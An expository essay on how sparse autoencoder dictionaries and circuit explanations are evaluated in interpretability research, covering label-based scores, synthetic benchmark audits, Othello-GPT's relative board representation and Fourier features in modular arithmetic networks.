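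Finally, a dictionary can be correct in the sense that it serves a stated purpose, though this can conflict with naming the model's variables. The forum post imagines an SAE trained on a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The model computes with a broad "power dynamics" feature, but the deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction, so one latent fires on every instance of strategic deception. That latent detects deception in the two games but could miss it elsewhere. Whether it is correct for its purpose depends on where people intend to use it.

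### Is there a single correct decomposition?

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a model computes with is a feature that has its own direction and a meaning humans can understand in isolation. A long enough list of features would then completely describe the model. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, whom Leask and colleagues credit for the coloured shapes, questioned this hypothesis in 2024. Many features have their own direction, but some of what a model knows may not. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a long search favoured it, without storing that reason anywhere. It is also unclear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one, or a combination of breeds.

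Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to split further). To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now counted twice. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing the same things more coarsely.

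To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and splitting the Einstein latent doesn't prove that GPT-2 computes with the parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task, but have no method for finding it.

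*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that one correct dictionary may exist. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of directions, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active latents per input, and that any dictionary with fewer directions needs at least twice as many active latents for some inputs. In the coloured-shapes example, nine latents are enough only because colour and shape always have the same strength. If the strengths varied separately, a single "blue square" latent could not reproduce both.

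They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. They also found a latent that disappeared and came back as the SAEs grew. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent covered most inputs beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent missed most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which now had their own latents. With 131,072, a single latent again covered at least 93% of the inputs in each of these groups. The latent no longer missed these inputs at the middle size when the smaller SAEs could use more latents at once, so some of SAEs' instability may come from too strict a limit on active latents.

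The theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums, which sceptics question, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have not yet tested models that generate text. But their results weaken the argument that, since SAEs are unstable, no correct decomposition exists.

The same question arises for explanations of how a model's parts work together. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates,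 such as AND and OR, in about 536 consistent ways.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, taking two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore don't always narrow the explanations to one, although they did in the network with two copying nodes. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow them to one either. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

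These networks were tiny, but researchers have since found similar results in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports alternative circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and leaves open whether circuits built from SAE latents have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, which is that a large model contains so many possible circuits that some with little overlap will produce nearly the same output. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. The alternatives in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, so alternative circuits can't always be different views of one mechanism.

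Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. But uniqueness does matter for label-based scores, because the labels may match one valid decomposition and miss another. Some decompositions can still be ruled out because they reconstruct the activations badly or fail when researchers intervene on the model.

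### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. A concept is known if the user chooses it beforehand, for example to detect mentions of dogs or make a chatbot less sycophantic. It is unknown if the user has a question but doesn't know which concept will answer it.

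Most of the disappointing results for SAEs involve known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues think this is expected because the SAE's copy of the activations contains less information than the original. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it.

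SAEs have done better when the goal was to discover a concept rather than detect a known one. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable latent does less damage here than in a detector, because researchers can label the headlines for the concept directly and check whether the hypothesis holds.

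If this distinction is right, a label-based score is weak evidence of an SAE's value for discovery, because it starts from concepts that someone has already chosen. However, an "unknown" concept here may be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. A latent that no one can describe would be as useless for generating hypotheses as for matching labels.

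Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts, in response to the objection that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known ones. They also accept that there is no sharp divide in how useful SAEs are for the two, since newer methods have made SAEs more competitive on known concepts.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) casts doubt on SAEs' advantage in discovery. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave a language model a searchable database of 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, instead of training an SAE. Their system looks up activations similar to the one under study, names a common theme, subtracts the theme's direction and searches again. On congressional bills and Wikipedia passages, its lists of five concepts covered the main topics better than an SAE's lists did. The comparison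 was somewhat unfavourable to the SAE, which was general-purpose, whereas Movva and colleagues had trained theirs for each dataset. Balasubramanian and Feizi also had to add legal documents to their database before the system did well on the bills. They scored the concepts against human annotations or the document itself, so finding a feature of the model that no reader would notice in the text did not improve the score.

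Testing discovery without using labels is hard. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withholds the labels of objects in photographs while training SAEs on an image model, then checks whether the latents match those labels. For example, the SAEs recovered "toilet", but principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, did not. The test relies on the assumption that a method that rediscovers concepts people can name will also find concepts they can't.

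## How a label-based score can mark down a correct dictionary

The Karate Club has two good divisions, and only one of them matches the faction labels. Constructing a similar case for a language model requires a task simple enough that researchers know which properties of the input matter. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) chose the completion of short sentences about one person giving something to another. They used labels to build a dictionary for this task and compared SAEs with it. They also described several other dictionaries that could represent the same sentences but would score very differently against the labels.

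### The indirect-object task

A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of Makelov and colleagues' test prompts right. Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how the model does this task. Some parts of the model detect which name occurs twice and where it first appeared. Later parts use this information to copy the other name instead of the repeated one.

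Three properties of a prompt therefore matter: the recipient (Mary), the giver (John) and the order in which the first clause mentions them. For each value of each property, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of all prompts with that value, then subtracted the average over all prompts. This gave them one direction for each possible recipient, one for each possible giver and one for each order. An activation is then approximately a sum:

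activation ≈ overall average + recipient(Mary) + giver(John) + order(recipient first)

To change the recipient from Mary to Ann, Makelov and colleagues subtracted recipient(Mary) and added recipient(Ann). They tried such edits at several stages of the model's computation, and compared each one with inserting the activation from a real prompt about Ann. The edit and the insertion gave the same next word more than 80% of the time, so these labels suit the model well. Labeling each prompt by its first, second and third name looks just as natural, but the resulting dictionary was a poor approximation.

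They then used the successful dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs. They admit that such tests "risk overlooking useful feature dictionaries that do not align with this human-chosen ontology". In a revised version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) call their choice of labels a central limitation. They also advise against comparing latents with the labelled directions one by one, because several dictionaries may be good.

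### Five dictionaries for the same sentences

The simplest dictionary is the one above, with a separate latent for each recipient, each giver and each order. Makelov and colleagues discuss possible alternatives in an appendix.

**Name and order together.** This dictionary has one latent for "Mary is the recipient and comes first" and another for "Mary is the recipient and comes second", with similar latents for givers. It needs no separate latents for order, because each name's direction can include half of the order direction:

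recipient(Mary, recipient first) = recipient(Mary) + ½ order(recipient first)

giver(John, recipient first) = giver(John) + ½ order(recipient first)

The sum of these two directions is exactly the same as before. Makelov and colleagues built both versions from GPT-2's activations and found that they gave nearly identical reconstructions.

The model might represent "Mary" as a strong direction for names usually given to women, plus a weak correction that distinguishes Mary from the others. Changing a name then takes two replacements instead of one. The correction is active only for Mary, so it detects the name perfectly, but its direction may be far from the labelled one. If the gender part is three times as strong as the correction and at right angles to it, the cosine between the correction and the full name direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The same latent would therefore get a perfect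 label-based score for detection but a low one for similarity to the labelled direction.

In a dictionary of overlapping pairs, each latent covers two names, and each name belongs to two pairs. No single latent stands for Mary alone, but her two latents together do. Makelov and colleagues consider this dictionary somewhat interpretable and probably usable for editing.

A dictionary could also have a separate latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order. With the 216 names in the dataset, that would take 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 latents, far more than in any SAE that Makelov and colleagues trained. They treat this as the worst case. Such a dictionary amounts to memorising the prompts, and you can't change the recipient without replacing the whole description.

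According to Makelov and colleagues, the SAEs they trained were closer to the overlapping groups than to any of the other dictionaries in the appendix. One latent covered 23 recipients' names, and another covered recipients whose names began with "E". The second group would look odd to someone expecting one latent per person, but it followed a rule that also held outside the task. On ordinary web text, the latent fired just before words beginning with "E", apparently in response to earlier words beginning with the same letter.

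The resemblance makes the pairs worth taking seriously as a test of the scores. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 itself stores names in overlapping groups, since one direction per name worked well for editing. Some of the groups may come from faults in the SAEs, which also tended to miss the weaker of two properties and to split a simple binary property into many latents.

### Ten names in a circle

The following example is an illustrative calculation, not a result from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose there are only ten names. The recipient and the giver can be any two different people, and every combination of recipient, giver and order is equally common. Arrange the names in a circle, with Mary between Ann and Sue. The model has one feature for each pair of neighbours, and it represents a recipient by adding that person's two pair features at equal strength:

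Mary = (Ann, Mary) + (Mary, Sue)

It represents givers in the same way, with a separate set of pairs. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these features. Its dictionary is correct in the sense of matching the process that generated the activations. It also isn't missing any information, because the latents for (Ann, Mary) and (Mary, Sue) are active together only when Mary is the recipient.

We can score this dictionary against the label "the recipient is Mary". The latent for (Mary, Sue) fires on every prompt in which Mary is the recipient, so its recall is 1. It fires equally often when Sue is the recipient, so its precision is 1/2. Its F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2 + 1) ≈ 0.67, and no other latent does better. A dictionary with one latent per name would score 1.

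Comparing directions doesn't help. If the pair directions are perpendicular and have length one, the direction for Mary lies halfway between two of them, and its cosine with either is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Subtracting the average over all names first, as Makelov and colleagues do, lowers the cosine to 0.63.

The score can fall further if the dictionary becomes more compact. Five features form ten different pairs, one for each of the ten names, so the model could represent the recipients with only five features. Two active latents would still identify each person exactly, but each latent would fire for four people, so its precision would be 1/4 and its F1 0.4.

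In the version with ten pairs, however, representing Mary with two latents of strength 1 takes a total strength of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal would need only √2 ≈ 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with one latent per name. An SAE trained on this model might learn the names instead of the pairs and get a perfect score, even though the model's own features were the pairs. It could not do this with only five latents for ten names.

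With ten names, the dictionary that memorises combinations has 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 latents, and Mary is the recipient in 18 of the combinations. A latent for one of those 18 fires only when Mary is the recipient, so its precision is 1, but it misses the other 17, so its recall is 1/18. Its F1 is 2/19, or about 0.11. A test that matches each label with a single latent would rightly rank this dictionary last.

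Some tests allow several latents to match a label together. The simplest way is to join them with OR, so that the group counts as on whenever at least one member is on. If we join all 18 latents for Mary this way, the group fires on exactly the prompts in which she is the recipient, for an F1 of 1. If we join the two pair latents this way, the group fires for Ann, Mary and Sue, so its precision drops to 1/3 and its F1 to 0.5. To pick out Mary, we have to join the pair latents with AND, so that the group counts as on only when both are on.

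The table compares all five dictionaries on the label "the recipient is Mary". The latent counts include the latents for givers and order. The last column is the accuracy of sparse probing with two latents, on a sample in which Mary is the recipient half the time.

| Dictionary | Latents | F1, one latent | F1, up to three joined with OR | F1, any number joined with OR | Accuracy, two-latent classifier |
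|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per name | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name and order together | 40 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender plus a correction | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One latent per combination | 180 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.56 |

With unlimited OR matching, the memorising dictionary scores as high as the best and higher than the pairs. Limiting the group size prevents this, because k memorising latents joined together have an F1 of 2k/(18 + k), which exceeds the pairs' 0.67 only when k is at least ten.

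Pair latents and latents that combine name and order both have an F1 of 0.67 when matched one at a time. A pair latent gets this score because it is too broad for the label, and a latent for "Mary comes first" gets it because it is too narrow. Combining latents with OR can make up for ones that are too narrow but not for ones that are too broad.

Sparse probing handles both, because its classifier adds up the strengths of the latents and sets its own threshold. For the pairs, the threshold can be 1.5, and only Mary's total exceeds it. Even with one latent, accuracy on the pairs is 0.94, because only Sue, of the nine other recipients, causes a false alarm.

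Another solution is to combine the labels instead of the latents. Makelov and colleagues looked for the best description of each latent among single names, names in a given position, and groups of up to ten names (30 for SAEs trained on general text). A pair latent then matches "the recipient is Mary or Sue" perfectly. For a latent that represents one memorised combination, the best description would be "Mary is the recipient and comes first", with an F1 of 0.2.

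It is hard to decide which descriptions to allow. There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten names out of 216, so a search through all of them would find a good description for many latents that follow no rule. Makelov and colleagues limited the search by ranking the names by their individual F1 and joining only the top ones. They also point out that the best possible description of any latent is the set of inputs on which it fires. A useful description has to be simple as well as accurate, and they concede that simplicity is harder to define.

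F1 can also mislead because it doesn't account for how strongly a latent activates. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 when Mary is the recipient and 0.1 when anyone else is. Its strength is enough to identify Mary. But it is active on every example, so if Mary is the recipient in a tenth of them, its precision is 1/10 and its F1 is 0.18. Makelov and colleagues list this as a limitation of the score.

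### Matching labels with groups of latents

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with human concepts, and they use an OR-based method to match latents with labels. They argue that researchers widely regard human judgement as the best test of interpretability, and that annotations are a practical substitute because they record what people consistently notice. Nothing in an SAE's training ensures that its latents will correspond to human concepts, even if it reconstructs the activations well. Klotz and colleagues therefore think researchers have to measure the correspondence directly.

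This is a reasonable definition for anyone who plans to read the latents. Someone checking whether the model has detected Mary would find one latent for her easier to use than two that she shares with Ann and Sue. By this definition, the pairs deserve their lower score, even though the model uses them.

For each label, the matching algorithm builds a group of latents step by step:

1. It finds the latent that best matches the labelled images, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall.
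2. It removes the images on which that latent fires from the list of labelled images still to be covered, and looks for the latent that best matches the remainder.
3. It joins the new latent to the group with OR, and stops if this doesn't raise the group's ordinary F1 or if the group has reached its maximum size, which is normally three.

The emphasis on precision makes sense because later latents can add the missing images, but combining them with OR can never remove a false alarm. In the ten-name example, the algorithm would choose one of Mary's pair latents and stop at 0.67, because that latent already covers every prompt with Mary as the recipient.

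Klotz and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as leg colour, and on everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. To correct for chance matches, they subtract the scores of untrained SAEs, which rose steadily with dictionary size.

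Subtracting this baseline removes the advantage of having more random latents, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of memorising, because the latents for Mary's 18 combinations match her name by design. The limit of three latents is a better safeguard. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20, half of the bird attributes still used no more than five latents, and very few used more than ten. They suspect the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

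After the subtraction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. On the birds, with CLIP, two types of SAE scored highest with 256 and 512 latents, while the other two peaked at 2,048 and 4,096. On the everyday scenes, scores generally rose with size and then levelled off. All scores remained well below those of classifiers trained on CLIP's outputs with the labels, so the SAEs had isolated only part of the information in those outputs.

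A latent can match a label because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, and in another, an umbrella disappears from a street scene. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

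Their second score measures whether the matched latents respond to these changes. Suppose that when spots replace a plain breast, the group of latents for "spotted" switches on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, a net change of +0.35. The group for "plain" switches on in 5% and off in 30%, a net change of −0.25. The score is the first net change minus the second, 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. SAEs with random weights score close to zero.

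The two scores sometimes disagreed. For one type of SAE trained on the birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs with better matches did not respond better to edits overall, and when each label was matched with a single latent, they tended to respond worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size for this reason. The advice doesn't hold for every model, because one type of SAE trained on DINOv2's outputs for the birds responded best at the largest sizes.

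The edited pictures help expose latents that match a label by coincidence. The test examines only latents that the algorithm has already matched, so it can't help a latent that corresponds to no label. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't match a concept missing from the annotations, and they suggest that some unmatched latents may represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that matter to the image model.

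The concept a latent represents can also differ slightly from the annotated one. For the label "orange upperparts", the matched latents responded most strongly to four birds with orange plumage, but three of them had it on their underparts and so did not carry the label. The latents seem to represent orange in general. Another latent, matched with "sports ball", responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. F1 counts both kinds of mismatch as false alarms, but the first seems better described as a label that was too specific, and the second as a latent that did not separate an object from its surroundings.

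Klotz and colleagues also deliberately ignore how strongly a latent activates. In their view, a latent that is weakly active for one concept and strongly active for another has failed to separate the two and deserves a lower score. This defence of F1 is compatible with Makelov and colleagues' objection to it, because the two concern different aims. A latent that is strongly active for Mary and weakly active for everyone else contains the information needed to identify Mary, but someone who checks only whether the latent is active will not see it.

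### An audit with known features

A label-based score can therefore mark down a correct dictionary, but testing whether this happens in practice requires data for which the correct dictionary is known. Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own random direction. Some features are far more common than others. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together.

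Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for only a quarter of the features, and Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. For comparison, he built a perfect dictionary that contained exactly those features at the right strengths.

To measure an SAE's true quality, he paired each latent with a different feature so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall, then averaged the cosines of the pairs. He then used rank correlation to check whether the label-based scores put the SAEs in the same order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

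Some of Chanin's labels were Boolean mixtures, which combine two or three features with AND and OR. He used them because he thought that many human concepts probably correspond to a single feature of a model, but not all of them. For example, "the letter L" might be "capital L or lowercase l". One mixture was true if features 12 and 123 were both active or if feature 1,037 was active. Other mixtures included a feature too rare for the SAE to have learned, as if the human concept depended partly on something outside the dictionary.

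The table shows how well sparse probing tracked true quality. "Common" features are the 4,096 that the SAEs had room for, and "rare" features are the others.

| Label | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Mixture of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
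| Mixture of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The third row is the most reassuring because better SAEs tended to score higher even when the labels did not correspond to single features and depended partly on features outside the dictionary. The correlation was 0.55 with one latent and 0.82 with 16, which fits the ten-name example, where a classifier could recover a name perfectly from two latents but not from one. Labels that divide things up differently from the model are therefore less of a worry when the test can combine several latents.

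Giving the classifier more latents sometimes made the score less useful. When the label was a single common feature, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 99% with 16 latents, so the score no longer distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones. The correlation also depends on the definition of quality. Chanin's second measure of quality was whether latents fired on the same inputs as the features. For mixtures of common and rare features, its correlation with sparse probing was only about 0.5, however many latents the classifier used.

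The last two rows use irrelevant labels, which describe real features of the data that the SAE had no room to learn. With these labels, sparse probing was nearly useless as a guide to SAE quality, and for mixtures of rare features it slightly favoured the worse SAEs. A researcher who happened to choose such labels would see normal-looking scores and have no way to know that the ranking was meaningless.

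Spurious correlation removal (SCR), a label-based score that measures how well ablating a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier, did worse. At its standard setting of ten ablated latents, it ranked the perfect dictionary, which is correct by construction, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so ablating ten also removes several that have little to do with it.

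Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and true quality fell from 0.65 with ten ablated latents to −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether ablation can damage one classifier without damaging others, had about zero correlation with true quality at its standard setting. When Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's activations, SCR at the standard setting fell during training for two of them. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

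A correct dictionary can also score lower than another by chance. Chanin scored the same SAE several times with different random seeds and calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single comparison to be meaningful. For sparse probing with one latent, the gap had to be at least 0.035. A newer version with 113 tasks, which Chanin found to be the most reliable of the scores he audited, needed a gap of only 0.004. He also trained four similar variants of one SAE design three times each. On the original version of sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored highest each time.

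Sparse probing also can't detect wrong directions, because it uses only how strongly latents fire. Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE's reconstructions would have been nonsense, yet its sparse probing accuracy was 0.857, against 0.858 for the original. Automated interpretability did not detect the change either. SCR, TPP and RAVEL did, because their scores depend on the effects of changing the latents.

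The audit also doesn't test how the score would rank two dictionaries that represent the same activations equally well but divide them differently. Its artificial activations come from a single list of features, so there is one correct dictionary, and the 35 SAEs differ in how closely they approach it. None of them is a good alternative to it, as pairs of names are to single names. A high correlation across these SAEs therefore shows only that sparse probing usually gives higher scores to SAEs closer to that one dictionary.

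## Cases in which the labels were at fault

Chanin could tell which labels were unsuitable because he had chosen the true features himself. A researcher who suspects the labels used with a trained network needs other evidence, such as an experiment on the network or a second source for the same annotation. Researchers have found such evidence in several cases, and the labels were wrong in different ways.

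### Black and white in Othello

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move flips every line of enemy discs that it traps between two of the player's own, so a disc may change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The model received only the list of moves, such as "A4", and never the board or the rules. Even so, in games it had not seen before, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

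Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes, classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. The error on an untrained network was 27–29%, so training seemed to have made little difference. A nonlinear probe, with an extra layer of its own, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a linear form.

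The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suspected that this result came from a linear representation of something simpler. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how he came across a neuron that seemed to change its meaning with every move. On odd-numbered moves, it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the opposite colours. But the model predicts the moves of both players, who alternate, so the neuron was consistent if one called the discs "theirs" and "mine" instead of white and black.

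To see why this defeats a linear probe, suppose a direction has a strength of +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for a disc that belongs to the opponent:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

Black discs have a strength of +1 in one row and −1 in another, and so do white discs, so no cutoff separates the colours. Adding a second direction for whose turn it is doesn't help, because no weighted sum of the two strengths puts both black rows on one side of a cutoff and both white rows on the other. A nonlinear probe can combine the two strengths to recover the colours, and Nanda thinks Li and colleagues' probe did this.

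Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the two sets of labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes reached an accuracy of at most 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty, but reached 99.6% when the labels were mine, yours and empty.

Even an accurate probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use in its predictions. To test whether the model uses the new variable, Nanda and colleagues edited the activations. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

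However, Li and colleagues' editing method, which used the nonlinear probe for black and white, left only 0.12 errors. The editing test shows that the model uses its representation of the board, but it gives little reason to prefer one set of labels over the other. The better argument for "mine" and "yours" is that a simple addition does the same job as Li and colleagues' edit, which took many small steps to compute. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

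A model trained to predict Othello moves has been cited as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The original labels recorded each disc as black or white, which seems natural to someone looking at the board. But if every disc changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so a model that predicts both players' moves needs only one set of rules if it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The original labels were accurate, but they described a different variable from the one the model used.

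This question is now largely settled. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also found that linear probes worked with the relative labels, reaching 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy depending on the layer. The relative labels still don't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty.

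### Numbers stored as waves

Othello-GPT represented discs on squares, as a person would expect, but networks trained on modular addition use parts that look nothing like what the obvious labels describe.

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3 because the numbers wrap around after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network turned each number into an angle and computed with the angle's sine and cosine, so the obvious labels for its activations, such as "the first number is 8", did not describe the quantities it used.

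On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Two identities from trigonometry give the cosine and sine of a sum of angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 + 7, they give:

cos(450°) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(450°) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three hours, so the answer is 3.

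To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate as cos(A + B − C), where C is the candidate's angle. In the example, 3 gets the highest possible score of 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbours would score almost as high as the right answer. The network widens the gap by adding up scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. If a second clock moves by 150° per hour, 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it, which brings their totals to 0. The right answer totals 2, and no other candidate totals more than 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five speeds, or frequencies.

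They didn't compute a label-based score, but such a score could have been misleading. Suppose a latent tracks the cosine of the first number's position on a 12-hour clock and is active whenever the cosine is positive, which happens for 10, 11, 0, 1 and 2. As a detector of "the first number is 0", it has a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33, and it does no better for any other number. A classifier that combined enough sines and cosines could identify every number, much as the network picks out its answer. Its high accuracy would be real, but a researcher who saw only that result would learn nothing about the sines and cosines.

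The evidence for the waves comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activity with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the error by only 3% and had no effect on accuracy.

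Researchers have since revised part of this account. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that some networks multiply sines and cosines, as in the example, while others add them. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of each type. They found that the activations of both formed a flat disc, the shape that addition produces, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

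In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the Clock's formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial outputs built with the Pizza, and vice versa, so a good fit doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. By Zhong and colleagues' own measure, the networks in that study resemble the Clock. How networks combine the waves is therefore still in dispute, but all of these accounts start from sines and cosines, so the numbers are not better labels under any of them.

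Modular multiplication led to a similar mistake. Furuta and colleagues had found that networks trained on it used waves of every frequency, with no clear pattern, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced the apparent mess to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

On a clock with seven hours, we can turn multiplication into addition by listing the numbers from 1 to 6 as successive powers of 3. Starting with 3⁰, the powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we count positions from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions and look up the number at position 5, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, and 12 − 7 = 5.

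Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it with the numbers in their usual order and in a new order. In the usual order, none of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. In the new order, 496 did, and only four frequencies had much weight.

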